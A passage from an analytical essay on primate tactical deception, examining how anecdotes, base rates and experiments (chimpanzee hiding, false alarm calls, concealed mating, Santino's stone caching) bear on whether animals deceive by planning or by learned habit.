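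We can test Heyes's advice on two imaginary juveniles. An experimenter has rewarded one 200 times for screaming near a feeding adult, and the other has never been rewarded for an unprovoked scream. Suppose that both behave as a planner would in every row of the table above, screaming when JG's back is turned and keeping quiet when they are full or when the only helper is too low-ranking to be useful. Heyes is right about this case, because it would be odd to say that the untrained juvenile plans and the trained one acts from habit when both seem to choose the scream for its expected effect.

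If observers have seen each juvenile scream only once, they don't know how either would behave in the other situations, so the training history becomes useful evidence. A juvenile rewarded 200 times for a single routine is more likely to keep screaming when the scream can't work. Origin therefore shouldn't decide whether an act is intentional, but when observers have seen only a few uses, it helps them predict the ones they haven't seen. Nearly all the primate records describe only a few uses. This makes Heyes's advice difficult to follow, because her first stage depends on seeing how flexible an act is, and one or two sightings seldom show that.

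### The transfer test

An experiment can provide both a record of the animal's history and evidence of its flexibility. In a transfer test, the experimenter first trains the animal and so knows how it has been rewarded for the act. The experimenter then changes the situation so that a habit and an understanding of the task would lead to different choices, and records what the animal does the first time.

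Whiten and Byrne quoted Dennett's complaint that careful experiments on chimpanzee deception had the frustrating side effect of giving behaviourists a long training history to cite. In a transfer test that history is an advantage, because the experimenter can design the new situation around exactly what the animal has learned.

Only the first trial in the changed situation is free of new learning, so the average score over many trials can't by itself show whether an animal understood the new situation or learned it quickly. Suppose an animal chooses correctly on 75% of 20 test trials, where guessing would give 50%. An animal that guessed on the first three trials, learned from the results, and then chose correctly on 80% of the other 17 would also average about 15 correct out of 20.

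A single first trial is weak evidence, because an animal guessing between two options will be right half the time. Researchers can instead test several animals once each. If ten animals are guessing, nine or more will be right on their first trial only about 1% of the time. Researchers can also reward every choice during the test, correct or not, so that the animals can't learn from the rewards which choice is right. This makes later trials more useful.

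In his commentary, the psychologist Gordon Gallup suggested giving animals experience with blindfolds and opaque goggles, then seeing how a subordinate baboon behaves near a little prized food when the dominant male is blindfolded. If attacks have taught the subordinate not to reach for food while the male is facing it, it should still hold back out of habit. If it takes the food at the first opportunity, it may be drawing on its own experience of wearing a blindfold. Gallup suggested a similar test of hearing, using ear plugs, and guessed that a baboon would fail it.

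The blindfold test doesn't rule out a learned habit, because a blindfold hides the eyes. A subordinate that had safely taken food from sleeping males might have learned to reach whenever it saw no open eyes, and would then do the same with a blindfolded male. A test that excludes this habit needs a new situation in which the cue the animal already knows doesn't help.

Heyes later proposed using transfer tests to find out whether chimpanzees have the concept "see". The chimpanzees would first go through conditional discrimination training, in which the right choice depends on some further cue. A test could then use two pairs of goggles that look equally opaque from the outside and differ visibly only in rim colour, although the wearer can see through one pair. The chimpanzees could discover which pair is which only by putting them on, and the colours would have no history of reward in dealings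 with others.

One kind of learning could explain even a perfect score on such a test. Baldwin complained that Whiten and Byrne had ignored research on learning sets, which animals acquire by solving many problems of the same type until they can solve a new one in a trial or two. An animal with enough varied training might therefore succeed at once. But it would have learned a general way of solving such problems, which is much closer to knowledge of how things work than to a fixed response to a particular sight, so the two sides may have little left to disagree about.

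Researchers have since moved from training animals and then giving them transfer tests towards testing them without prior training. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, thought the methods had become more limited since about 2000 and the research programme seemed to be in trouble. Testing untrained animals avoids Whiten and Byrne's worry about drilling them in rules, but the experimenter, like a field observer, has to guess what the animals learned before the test.

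A field observer may occasionally find a natural transfer test. JG was the only adult male in PA's group, so the arrival of another would have changed the conditions under which PA's screams had worked. If PA screamed for the newcomer too, habit would explain it, because one adult male is much like another. The test would be better if PA saw the newcomer ignore other juveniles' screams. A planner should then not scream when the newcomer was the only male nearby, whereas a juvenile with a habit would probably scream at least once, without result. The observer would have to see PA's first meeting with a feeding adult under these conditions, but would know when the new male had arrived and could start following PA that day.

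## Are anecdotes evidence?

Almost everything researchers knew in 1988 about ME, PA and Q came from anecdotes, reports of particular events that somebody happened to see. Several commentators doubted that such reports could support any conclusion about deception, and some thought psychologists had already tried the method and abandoned it for good reasons.

An observation is evidence for a claim if we would expect it more when the claim is true than when it is false. So an accurate anecdote can still be useless if somebody would have had such a story to tell whether or not the claim was true.

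### The Victorian precedent

Bernstein compared the 1988 survey to W. Lauder Lindsay's *Mind in the Lower Animals*, published in 1880. Lindsay collected written reports from people he considered reliable. He looked for recurring patterns rather than commenting on single anecdotes, and classified the patterns by what the behaviour achieved. He concluded that animals commit suicide and crimes, and he thought the outrage of their fellows confirmed the crimes. According to Burghardt, Romanes, who published a similar book in 1883, was more careful than many of his predecessors. Burghardt also pointed out that Morgan, who usually gets the credit for ending the practice, had only asked for a more critical use of anecdotes. Morgan's own books are full of them, though he wanted experiments to decide the important questions.

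Bernstein chose his example well. Lindsay also had trusted informants, repeated patterns and a classification by function, so those features can't be enough to make a collection of anecdotes reliable. Whiten and Byrne did avoid the mistake Bernstein thought Lindsay had made, of assuming that the consequences of an act are as obvious to the animal as to an observer looking back. But that does not correct any bias in which stories reached them.

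### Dreams and lost dogs

Bernstein imagined sending out a questionnaire asking people to report dreams that were followed by an accident to the person dreamed about. Many people who had had such dreams would reply, while doubters would probably write only to scold him. He wouldn't know how many such dreams to expect by chance, or what to compare them with. He thought questionnaires were a good way to study beliefs and attitudes but a poor way to collect objective data, and he asked whether any of this changes if the questionnaire is about animal deception.

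The replies could all be true. Suppose a million people each dream about a friend once a week, and one time in 10,000 the friend has an accident the next day. About 100 people a week would then have an honest and striking report to send.

Thorndike had made a similar complaint, which Burghardt quoted, about stories of clever pets. Dogs get lost hundreds of times and nobody reports it to a scientific magazine, but if one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story spreads at once. Thousands of cats sit yowling at closed doors, but the one that claws at the knob gets into the books as the typical cat. Gorillas, likewise, must often sit down to groom while others walk past, and no primatologist would have written to St Andrews about one that then got up and walked on.

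Whiten and Byrne kept null replies from people who had seen no deception, but these help only a little because they don't record how often an animal did the same thing and gained nothing.

Selection is even more of a problem when the supposed trick is to do nothing. Bernstein noted that at any moment there are thousands of things an animal is not doing, so a failure to respond is very hard to measure. It is hard to say, for example, how often a gorilla doesn't look at a vine. Dunbar's silent geladas are a better case than most, because an observer could count how often pairs that mate openly are also silent.

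### How many coincidences should we expect?

Whiten and Byrne's error rate of 1 in 1,000 for a baboon's well-timed grooming applies to a single minute, but a survey covers every minute in which the grooming would have looked like a trick. Suppose there were 5,000 such minutes, or about 83 hours, in which a male near some female had something she wanted. That is less than 44 minutes for each of the 115 people who received the questionnaire. We would expect 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 coincidences, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^5000, or over 99%.

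Gallup made the general point in his commentary that the chance of finding a spurious case of deception rises with the number of observations. We should also expect more than five coincidences, because other acts besides grooming would have qualified. If observers would have accepted any of ten equally rare acts, we would expect about 50.

Even an accurate report of a single well-timed grooming is therefore almost no evidence of deception, because we would expect one whether or not baboons deceive. The number of such events can be much better evidence. The table compares females whose grooming is unrelated to the meat with females who also groom to distract the male, on average five times in the same 5,000 minutes.

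| Well-timed groomings in 5,000 minutes | Chance if all are coincidences | Chance if females also do it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| At least 5 | 56% | 97% |
| At least 8 | 13% | 78% |
| At least 10 | 3% | 54% |
| At least 12 | 0.5% | 30% |

Twelve well-timed groomings would be strong evidence against coincidence, but one is no evidence at all. To use the table, an observer needs to know how many well-timed groomings there were, how many minutes offered the opportunity, and how often the female groomed that male at other times. Nobody had these numbers for any of the 1988 records, so the figures here are illustrative.

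The calculation assumes that the minutes are independent. If grooming under the chin comes in bouts of five minutes, the same rate of 1 minute in 1,000 means about one bout in 5,000 continuous minutes, and the chance of at least one coincidence drops to about 63%, which is still far too high to ignore.

A very specific act is less likely to be a coincidence. If the female's exact manner of grooming occurs in only one minute in 100,000, the chance of a coincidence somewhere in 5,000 minutes is about 5%. But observers usually choose the details after the event, and any grooming looks unlikely if one specifies the hand, the angle of the chin and the time of day. The specificity therefore counts as evidence only if somebody decided beforehand which details would matter.

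### Do independent observers help?

Whiten and Byrne put a good deal of weight on agreement between observers. They thought we could be confident that a pattern was real when independent observers, perhaps studying different species, clearly described the same method of deception.

Agreement between observers makes it less likely that one of them misread a glance or improved a story. Ristau complained that field reports usually pass along "research grapevines", changing with each retelling, and a catalogue that keeps each contributor's full account at least prevents that. But agreement does much less to rule out coincidence. If ten observers each watch 500 suitable minutes, and each has about a 39% chance of seeing a coincidental grooming, about four of them could truthfully report the same trick. It would help if observers also reported how many minutes they watched and how often nothing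 came of the act.

The 1988 observers were not entirely independent, since they had all received the same definition of tactical deception and the same baboon examples. Most contributors drew on written records, so the request can't have changed what they had written down, but it did affect which notes they thought worth sending. Some of the resemblance between the records must come from this selection.

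Menzel, who had studied chimpanzees in a large enclosure, gave an example of how baseline data can make an observation more than an anecdote. A chimpanzee that knew where food was hidden took a roundabout route when it was with a companion that usually seized all of it. It went fairly directly when that companion was absent and it was with an animal that begged for only a small share. Menzel conceded that his 1974 description might sound anecdotal, but asked readers to look at the baseline data in the rest of the paper, which allow the detour to be compared with the more direct journeys.

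The new questionnaire only partly achieved this. Whiten and Byrne asked for "good contextual background and control data" in their introduction to it, but none of the ten questions asked how often the animal performed the act when it had nothing to gain, or how often the trick failed. The last question, on hours spent observing the species, gives a rough idea of how many chances there were for coincidence. They also argued that their informants could supply less background because they knew the normal behaviour of their species so well. This may be true, but it means that only the observer knows the base rate and nobody else can check it.

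### Interpretation inside the description

An observer's conclusions can also get into the description. Thomas used the example of de Waal's record of Dandy, the chimpanzee who covered his erection when Luit appeared. De Waal had written that Dandy and the female were courting "surreptitiously", and that Dandy was looking around to see whether other males were watching. Thomas asked how de Waal, having already inferred that much, could have avoided seeing the next act as a deception.

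Thomas removed the inferences from Altmann's record of female baboons who "pretend" to be interested in grooming a mother when they are really interested in her infant. He wrote that the observation is then "Female approaches and grooms mother; female sniffs, touches, or holds infant."

Nothing in that sentence suggests deception, but Thomas also left out Altmann's report that mothers with young infants are often very well groomed. Researchers could check this by counting how often females groom a mother before and after she gives birth. An increase would show that the infant attracted the groomers, but not that they deceived anyone.

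De Waal's record also keeps some of its force without the inferences. It still includes the timing and the position of Dandy's hands, which made the case interesting, and it did not need to describe his behavior as surreptitious.

Whiten and Byrne replied that Thomas couldn't follow his own rule. He had suggested that the baboons in one of their examples might have been playing "follow the leader", which credits the animals with at least as much as "chase" does. His rewriting of Altmann has the same weakness, since it keeps "grooms", and he had listed "groom" among the words that imply an intention. It seems impossible to describe social behaviour usefully without some such words. Thomas accepted that his standard would postpone or even rule out the study of deception in primates, and said this might not be a bad thing.

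A less drastic rule would be to record what the animals did separately from the observer's interpretation, so that a reader who rejects the interpretation can still use the observations. If de Waal and Altmann had written their accounts this way, Thomas would have had little to remove.

### Fossey's two gorillas

Humphrey concentrated on two records by Dian Fossey, because he knew both the gorillas and the observer. He didn't think her reports should always be taken at face value. He quoted a passage from her book *Gorillas in the Mist* in which she was overwhelmed by her rapport with a gorilla called Macho. He thought she identified so closely with the gorillas, and was so protective of their reputation relative to other apes, that she saw human qualities everywhere.

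In record 2, the gorilla S sat and groomed herself until her companions had gone ahead, then climbed a tree for a clump of vine. In Fossey's account, S looks up into the tree and "spies" the vine before sitting down. Humphrey asked how Fossey knew this. If she inferred it from what S did later, having already interpreted that as deception, she had assumed what the record was supposed to show.

Whiten and Byrne answered that waiting near the vine and then rushing to it without hesitation, once the others had gone, is evidence that S had seen it. That is fair, but it does not show when she saw it. S could have looked up for some other reason, sat down because she wanted to groom, and noticed the vine just before she climbed. The grooming was deceptive only if she had already seen the vine. Fossey could have strengthened the record by noting how long S looked up, where her gaze stopped, and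 whether she glanced at the tree again while grooming.

Humphrey had similar doubts about record 1, the case of Q and her six nests, and thought building the nests might be a displacement activity. Whiten and Byrne had also considered this possibility, and agreed with him about how to test it.

Fossey's wording also raises a simpler difficulty. She reported that most of the group were in their day nests at the time, so it was ordinary for Q to build a nest, and only the number and placing of the nests were odd. Fossey put "nests" and "nest-building" in quotation marks, which shows that she had decided they weren't genuine. She noted that Q sat in the first one only for a moment, but she didn't describe how the nests differed from those the rest of the group were using. If they were flimsier, that detail would have been better evidence than the quotation marks.

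Humphrey began his commentary with a scene from George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss*. Mr Riley recommends a school so warmly and implausibly that the reader assumes he stands to gain from it. Eliot then warns her "too sagacious readers" that deliberate scheming takes more mental effort than most people are prepared to make. Humphrey thought that Whiten and Byrne, like those readers, kept preferring the more dramatic interpretation. The analogy proves nothing about gorillas, but people who look for plots in human affairs may well look for them when watching apes.

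De Waal had a partial answer to the charge of bias. After six years with chimpanzees he began to study rhesus monkeys, with the same willingness to see devious intentions. He looked hard for deception in the monkeys but found very little, all of it simple. If he were merely credulous, he should have found plenty in both species. His expectations of each species could still have biased the comparison, but it is better than comparing reports from different observers, who may differ in how readily they see deception.

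### Washburn's five faults

Burghardt brought several of these complaints together by applying a 1908 checklist by the American psychologist Margaret Washburn. She had written that anyone who collects information through anecdotes faces at least one of five disadvantages, and often several.

| Washburn's fault | Burghardt's view of the 1988 records |
|---|---|
| The observer can't distinguish what he sees from what he infers | A minimal problem, though contributors may not always have kept the two apart |
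| He doesn't know the habits of the species | Does not apply |
| He doesn't know the individual animal's past | May apply to some records |
| He is fond of the animal and wants to show its superior intelligence | Still a danger, especially in a race to find humanlike traits |
| He wants to tell a good story | Still a danger, since "All the submitters of anecdotes were human" |

Whiten and Byrne agreed that affection and storytelling were the biggest dangers. But how much each fault matters depends on what the record is used to show. Ignorance of the animal's past is the most serious fault if we want to tell habit from planning, and Burghardt was perhaps too gentle about it, given how little the contributors could say about origins. The wish to tell a good story is worse if we want to know whether anything unusual happened at all, because it affects which events people report.

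Burghardt also asked how much problematic data adds up to one conclusive piece of evidence. The answer depends on whether the problems are the same each time. If one observer misjudges a gaze, another overrates her favourite animal and a third misremembers the order of events, their errors will partly cancel out in a large collection. A preference for events that make a good story won't cancel out, because nearly everyone has it and it always biases the collection in the same direction. Burghardt noted that even videotape wouldn't solve the problem of selectivity, since someone still has to choose what to keep.

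### Does a test have to be an experiment?

Bernstein accused Whiten and Byrne of dismissing experiments in favour of stories. They denied it, and their article does recommend several kinds of experiment. But they had also argued that science can't rely only on experimental manipulation, since astronomy would then be in trouble. Bernstein answered that astronomers made progress by measuring both what they wanted to explain and what might explain it, and working out how they were related.

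Dunbar defended observation more directly. He argued that the scientific method requires formulating hypotheses and testing them rigorously, and that scientists have relied on experiments mainly because other variables used to be so hard to control for. Statistics can now provide much of that control. An experiment is rigorous only to the extent that the experimenter identifies and excludes confounding variables, and interfering with the animals may introduce new ones.

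Dunbar's argument and Bernstein's do not really conflict. Dunbar was defending well-constructed analyses of observational data, such as those in astronomy. But astronomers record a planet's position whether or not it does anything surprising, and most of the 1988 records have no comparable routine observations to go with them. An observer could make these regular measurements without manipulating the animals.

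Whiten and Byrne noticed that nearly all the commentators who had worked with primates in natural or seminatural conditions supported them, as did the philosophers Bennett and Dennett. This is mildly reassuring, because field workers know best how the animals normally behave, but they are also the people most likely to be attached to the animals. Vernon Reynolds, an Oxford anthropologist and one of the supporters, expected better descriptions to turn the idea that primates can work out deceptions mentally from a probability into a certainty, and doubted that they would falsify it. Better descriptions would test the idea only if they could count against it.

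### What a single sighting can start

Whiten and Byrne wrote that anecdotes could never be more than a "jumping off point" for systematic work, and that many suggestive records do not make one conclusive record. Dennett stressed this because some enthusiasts had taken his limited defence of anecdotes as permission to skip the tedious experiments.

Infanticide among primates is the best example of a rare event that turned out to matter. Burghardt explained that it went unrecognised for years because it is so rare in the life of any individual. In their reply, Whiten and Byrne attributed the oversight to a bias against using rare observations. These explanations differ, since people can't be biased against something they never saw. In either case, ignoring isolated reports would have made the delay longer. But Burghardt added that infanticide is at least in principle an objective act. Observers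 who see a male kill an infant will agree about what he did, but they may disagree about what a baboon is doing when it stares across a valley.

Bates and Byrne later gave a more general reason for using anecdotes. Animals rarely do anything creative spontaneously, so standardised methods of observation usually miss it. They also thought experimenters had relied too much on tests designed for children and adult humans, which may not suit animals with very different senses and bodies. They hoped to use anecdotes to chart a species' creative abilities and to design suitable experiments that would confirm and extend what the anecdotes suggested.

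Byrne and Whiten thought analysis needed a series of similar records, and they also required observers to write down each anecdote immediately after the event. Prompt recording works well against the tendency to remember a story as neater than it was. It doesn't prevent selection, because an observer can promptly record every striking event and leave out the dull ones. A series of records has the same problem unless somebody has also counted the occasions on which the behaviour didn't occur.

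Even a carefully qualified anecdote may lose its qualifications when others cite it. *Misuse of anecdotes in primatology* (2005) examined how later writers cited single cases of tool use reported in the four main primatology journals. In 60% of cases, the writers didn't explicitly acknowledge that they were citing an anecdote. Less often, they exaggerated how frequently the event had happened or misrepresented its status. They got the animal wrong more often than the tool or what it was used on. These figures are for tool use, and the rate for deception may differ, but anyone who reads about Figan or Dandy in a later book would do well to find the original account.

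Some psychologists remained hostile to using anecdotes as evidence. Blumberg, in *Anthropomorphism and Evidence*, listed anecdotalism with mentalism and introspection as "fellow travelers" of anthropomorphism, and complained that for some theorists evidence seems to have become an inconvenience. But Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, explain that researchers generally start from the null hypothesis that an animal lacks the trait in question, which some scholars think creates a bias against attributing human traits to animals.

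The grooming example shows that both worries have some basis. If we required 12 well-timed groomings before accepting that females distract males on purpose, we would mistake coincidence for deception only 0.5% of the time, but we would miss real deception 70% of the time. If we required only one, we would almost never miss real deception, but we would almost always mistake coincidence for it. Collecting more data would reduce both errors. With 50,000 minutes of data instead of 5,000, we would expect about 50 events if all were coincidences and about 100 if half were deliberate, and those counts would be easy to tell apart.

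A single anecdote can also become useful much sooner if it leads to a prediction. Dennett had recommended provoking anecdotes by arranging controlled conditions in which an animal will do something otherwise highly improbable if the observer is right about it. This fixes the problem with the 1 in 1,000 calculation, because the observer has named the occasion beforehand. Griffin, a biologist at Rockefeller and Princeton, warned that rigid guidelines might stop people from noticing the unexpected, but observers can record a surprising behavior first and then use it to make a prediction.

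After Strum's female olive baboon first groomed a male and stole his kill, an observer could have predicted, without any experiment, that she would groom him the next time he made a kill. She did groom him again. If someone had written down that prediction beforehand, the second grooming would have been much better evidence against coincidence than the first, though it could still have been a habit.

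## What did experiments and systematic observation find?

Experiments can show whether a deception appeared at once in a new situation or only after practice, which hardly any of the 1988 records could show. In the best-known early experiment, deception took a great deal of practice, but in later ones it appeared almost at once. Systematic studies of monkeys have mostly measured how often a deception occurs, not how it began. The fullest account of how a deception began concerns a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo.

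### Learning to mislead

In the 1970s Emil Menzel walked one chimpanzee around an outdoor enclosure, hiding food as they went, while the rest of its group was out of sight, and then returned it to the group (Hunt 2020, *Chimpanzee Thought Transfer*). Whiten and Byrne took five of their records from Menzel's 1974 account. In three of them a chimpanzee avoided looking at something it wanted, and in two it led others away.

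Menzel's baseline data, which compare journeys with greedy and undemanding companions, are good evidence against coincidence but not against learned habit. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*, point out that a subordinate could have learned that whenever it moved towards hidden food, the dominant animal did too. Menzel's chimpanzees led others away repeatedly, so they had the opportunity to learn this.

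In an experiment they published in 1979, Guy Woodruff and David Premack trained four chimpanzees to show a helpful trainer which of two containers held food, and the trainer then gave them the food. A competitive trainer, who wore a mask, kept any food he found. With him, a chimpanzee got the food only by indicating the empty container.

In Woodruff and Premack's experiment, the chimpanzees treated the two trainers alike for the first 24 trials. They began to treat them differently after 60 to 120 trials, at first by giving the masked trainer fewer signs of where the food was. Two later pointed him to the empty container, but only after more than 200 trials. Hall et al., in *Manipulative gaze in chimpanzees*, distinguish deceiving by omission, such as averting one's gaze, from deceiving by commission, such as deliberately looking at the wrong place. Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees took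 much longer to learn to misdirect the trainer than to withhold information from him.

The chimpanzees' pointing for the helpful trainer served as the baseline. A chimpanzee pointing at random would send the masked trainer to the empty container half the time, so an occasional wrong point is not a sign of deception, but a lasting difference in how it points for the two trainers is. This difference appeared late enough that a learned rule could explain it. Hare and colleagues suggest that the mask served as a cue to withhold the signal, and note that skills learned this slowly do not easily generalise to new settings. Monkeys also took dozens or hundreds of trials in similar tests.

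However, the chimpanzees had spent 24 trials with the helpful trainer before the competitive one appeared, so they had to overcome a habit of honest pointing that the experimenters had created. Whiten and Byrne reported a similar difficulty in Silverman's work with a pig-tailed macaque. The monkey showed no social insight, but the set-up may have given it little chance to do so. The slow learning is therefore good evidence that these four chimpanzees did not work out the trick in this setting, but weak evidence about what chimpanzees can do in other settings.

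### Hiding from a person who takes the food

Hare and colleagues replaced pointing with competition over food, which required no training in how to signal. They tested eight chimpanzees, aged 5 to 26, at Leipzig Zoo. An experimenter sat in a transparent booth with a piece of banana on a sliding dish at each side. He gave the chimpanzee fruit juice through a tube so that it sat facing him. To reach a dish, the chimpanzee had to go round to that side of the booth.

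The animals were used to people who shared food, so the experimenter first taught them that he was a competitor. He stared straight ahead and pulled back whichever dish they approached. Seven of the eight stopped trying after 13 trials on average. The eighth kept trying through all 36 warm-up trials.

The chimpanzees then took three tests on separate days, each with ten trials per hiding condition. In one condition, the chimpanzee got the food if it hid. In the other, hiding brought no reward because the experimenter removed the food whichever side the chimpanzee chose. The table's last column gives the number of chimpanzees, out of eight, that hid the first time they approached the food in that condition.

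| Condition | Hidden approach | Exposed approach | Food for hiding? | Approaches hidden | Hid on first approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and chest, day 1 | Behind his back | Where he faced | Yes | 81% | 6 |
| Face versus chest, day 1 | Where only his chest pointed | Where he looked | No | 67% | 6 |
| Face and chest, day 2 | Behind his back | Where he faced | Yes | 79% | 5 |
| Occluder, day 2 | Behind an opaque screen | Behind a clear one | No | 71% | 7 |
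| Double occluder, day 3 | Behind two opaque screens | In the open | Yes | 80% | 6 |
| Split occluder, day 3 | Behind a solid screen | Behind two half-size screens with a gap | No | 77% | 7 |

Each test also had ten baseline trials in which the experimenter left the room and the chimpanzee could take both pieces. In these trials, the group had no preference on days 1 and 3. On day 2 it preferred the clear screen, and two chimpanzees chose it every time, so some of them seem to have disliked the opaque one. When the experimenter was present that day, the preference for the opaque screen was not statistically significant, but the chimpanzees avoided the clear screen significantly more than when he was away, so without the baseline trials they would have appeared to fail this condition.

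All eight chimpanzees hid on their first approach in at least four of the six conditions. A chimpanzee choosing sides at random would do that 34% of the time (22 of the 64 possible outcomes), and eight such chimpanzees would all do it about once in 5,000 experiments. But most of these first approaches came after other trials in which hiding had worked. The chimpanzees had the least practice on day 1, when six of the eight hid in each condition. Eight chimpanzees choosing at random would do at least that well in a given condition about 14% of the time, so the day 1 result is only suggestive.

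Later behaviour is also evidence against learning within the experiment. The chimpanzees hid no more often in the second three trials of a test than in the first three, and no more often in the last ten than in the first ten. They kept hiding in conditions where it never got them food. They hid somewhat more when it was rewarded (79% of approaches versus 66%), which Hare and colleagues attribute to the choice being clearer in those conditions. This gap did not widen during a session.

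The hiding appeared almost at once in a new apparatus, but to rule out habit, the situation must also have been of a new kind for these animals. Group-living chimpanzees lose food to higher-ranking animals, and any of these eight could have learned years earlier that food eaten out of sight is safer. Hare and colleagues accept something like this, concluding that the chimpanzees "flexibly generalized previous cognitive skills". Their results rule out the kind of repeated practice that may explain Woodruff and Premack's results, but not a habit the animals already had.

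They did try to rule out particular habits. Other researchers had suggested that chimpanzees feel safer beside barriers when competing for food, so in a final session the experimenter put up two screens that hid nothing and rewarded the chimpanzees for choosing the larger one. Only three of the eight chose it more often than the smaller one.

Another possible habit is for a chimpanzee to take the path where it can't see the competitor's face. The split occluder was meant to test this. A chimpanzee could position itself to avoid seeing the experimenter's face on either side, yet the group preferred the solid screen. However, a habit of going where less of the experimenter is visible would also predict that preference. The face-versus-chest condition is better evidence against both habits, because the experimenter was in full view on either side, but it also produced the weakest preference,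 at 67%.

The roundabout approaches are the most interesting result. In about 15% of trials in the first two tests, a chimpanzee first moved one to three metres away from the food and then came back along a hidden path. No chimpanzee did this when the experimenter was out of the room, or on day 3, when the screens already hid its departure. Hare and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees were hiding their attempt to hide. They also take the rarity of the detours as a sign that the animals were avoiding detection. This is much less convincing, since an animal that sometimes backs away when stared at would also make occasional detours. However, that explanation doesn't easily account for the lack of detours on day 3, when the experimenter was also staring straight ahead.

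Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, tested sound as well as sight. In the first experiment, chimpanzees could approach a human competitor unseen but then had to reach through either a clear tunnel or an opaque one, and they preferred the opaque one. In the second, both tunnels were clear and the human was looking away, but one tunnel opened loudly, and the chimpanzees preferred the silent one. Gallup had guessed in 1988 that a baboon would fail a test of what others can hear, but these chimpanzees at least behaved as if noise mattered.

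Other species give mixed results. The review *Gaze following* reports that orangutans showed no preference between the opaque and clear tunnels. In a simpler test, where animals chose between food guarded by a person and unguarded food, gibbons and several Old World monkeys succeeded. So did ring-tailed lemurs, which Dugmore had thought too unintelligent for tactical deception, while three other lemur species failed. Taking unguarded food is very different from misleading someone, but the ring-tailed lemurs' success is a reason to distrust the impressions on which observers based their null replies.

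### False alarms

Researchers in the field have looked for deception in alarm calls whose honest use is well known. Brandon Wheeler reported in 2009 that wild tufted capuchins give their alarm call for ground predators when feeding on food that others could take. The call sometimes distracts the other monkeys, but they often ignore alarms in this situation.

Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, tested two explanations for why listeners ignored false alarms. Listeners might hear a slight difference between false alarms and real ones, or they might discount any alarm given over food. If false alarms do sound different, the caller is not simply using its ordinary alarm for a new purpose, and the call might express the tension of competing for food. If they sound the same, the call better fits the definition of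 tactical deception, and a listener that ignores it risks being caught by a real predator.

*Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) studied a free-ranging band in China that people fed. Ten cameras in a hexagon filmed the feeding, which let the researchers identify each caller. They concluded that the monkeys used deceptive alarms and that adult females were the most likely to do so. Filming the feeding area helps with the selection problem that weakened the 1988 records, because the cameras also record calls that gained the caller nothing and meals without any calls.

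Capuchins that heard alarms responded less when there was food to compete for, whereas snub-nosed monkeys responded more as competition rose, and Wang and colleagues found no direct evidence of counter-deception. Dennett's argument about arms races would lead us to expect scepticism like the capuchins' where false alarms have become common. False alarms may not yet be common enough among snub-nosed monkeys to make listeners sceptical, or these monkeys may be more nervous in a crowd.

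Neither finding is evidence about how any one monkey came to call falsely. Under the habit explanation, a monkey need only give a genuine alarm near food and eat what its neighbours leave behind when they run. Adult females might call more because they have had years to repeat this, or because they have more to gain from a clear feeding place. To distinguish practice from planning, researchers would have to follow young monkeys and see whether their false alarms develop from real ones given at meals.

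### Hidden matings

Dunbar could report only five or six cases of acoustic hiding in geladas. Researchers have since studied concealed mating systematically, including le Roux and colleagues (2013) in geladas. Concealed mating is convenient to study because a dominant male clearly has an interest in preventing other males from mating, and observers can record where he is each time.

*Tactical deception in sociosexual behaviour of stump-tailed macaques (Macaca arctoides)* (2021) describes a captive group in which subordinate males had more sexual interactions when they were in a section of the enclosure where the top-ranking male was absent. The top-ranking male copulated most, but the second-ranking male's interactions lasted longer on average.

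The base rate is the share of time that the subordinates spent away from the top male. If they kept out of his way 70% of the time for reasons unrelated to mating, then 70% of their matings should take place away from him even if his presence made no difference. If 90% of their matings took place away from him, they would be mating more readily in his absence, but that might be because he drove them off whenever he was near.

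It is also doubtful that this behaviour is deceptive in Whiten and Byrne's sense. The macaque study defines tactical deception as an act that benefits the subject and disadvantages a competitor, which does not require anyone to misread anything. A male who mates in another part of the enclosure has hidden the mating from the top male, but has not necessarily misled him. The study relates the behaviour to operant conditioning, in which animals learn habits through reinforcement.

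*Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* (Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues, 2015) reports in its subtitle that macaques "use distance, not visibility". This is relevant to Kummer's record 26, in which a female hamadryas baboon groomed a young male behind a rock. If she was considering what her leader could see, a rock close to him would serve as well as a long walk. Macaques that rely on distance may need only a rule such as "mate when the dominant male is far away", which they could learn from his attacks. The result does not show that Kummer's female followed such a rule, since she was a different species and did use a rock. But it is a reason not to assume that a monkey out of sight chose its position by considering what another could see.

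### Santino before 2010

None of these studies recorded the first use of a trick by an individual whose earlier behaviour had been documented. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) came closest. Its subject, Santino, was born in Munich Zoo in 1978, moved to Furuvik Zoo in Sweden at the age of five, and became the dominant male of a small group at 16. The only other male died within a year, and Santino was the only male from then on.

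In 1997 the keepers noticed that Santino was throwing an unusual number of stones at visitors. When they cleaned his island, they found five piles of stones on the shore facing the public. A keeper then watched from hiding and saw him take stones from the moat in the morning and pile them up, hours before he threw them in dominance displays. In 1998 he began breaking pieces off the island's concrete surface and adding them to the piles.

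Mathias Osvath described this in 2009 as evidence of planning, noting that Santino was calm when he gathered the stones and agitated when he threw them. Critics objected that nobody had seen how he made the first piles, so he might have put stones on the shore for some other reason and later found them useful when visitors arrived. Osvath and Karvonen acknowledged that the missing data would have been valuable, and in 2010 they set out to record how his throwing begins each season.

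The researchers relied mainly on observations from the weeks before the zoo fully opened, when the only visitors were guided groups who knew about the throwing. An observer recorded Santino's behaviour from the moment a group arrived until 30 minutes after it left, and stayed out of his view whenever there were no visitors. At the end of each day, the researchers also collected any stones or pieces of concrete left on the island.

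### The first hidden stones

When the first group came, Santino made an ordinary dominance display, calling and walking aggressively on two legs with his hair on end. He had just broken pieces off the concrete. The guide moved the group back, and Santino did not throw anything. This happened three times in a row.

The group returned 190 minutes later. This time Santino walked towards it without any display, holding two pieces of concrete in one hand. He stopped to pick an apple out of the water and took a bite as he kept walking. When he was just within range, he suddenly threw. Osvath and Karvonen classify this as presenting a neutral image, one of Whiten and Byrne's subclasses. Photographs show him 31, 15 and 1 seconds before the throw, so readers need not rely entirely on the guide's impression that he did not look about to throw.

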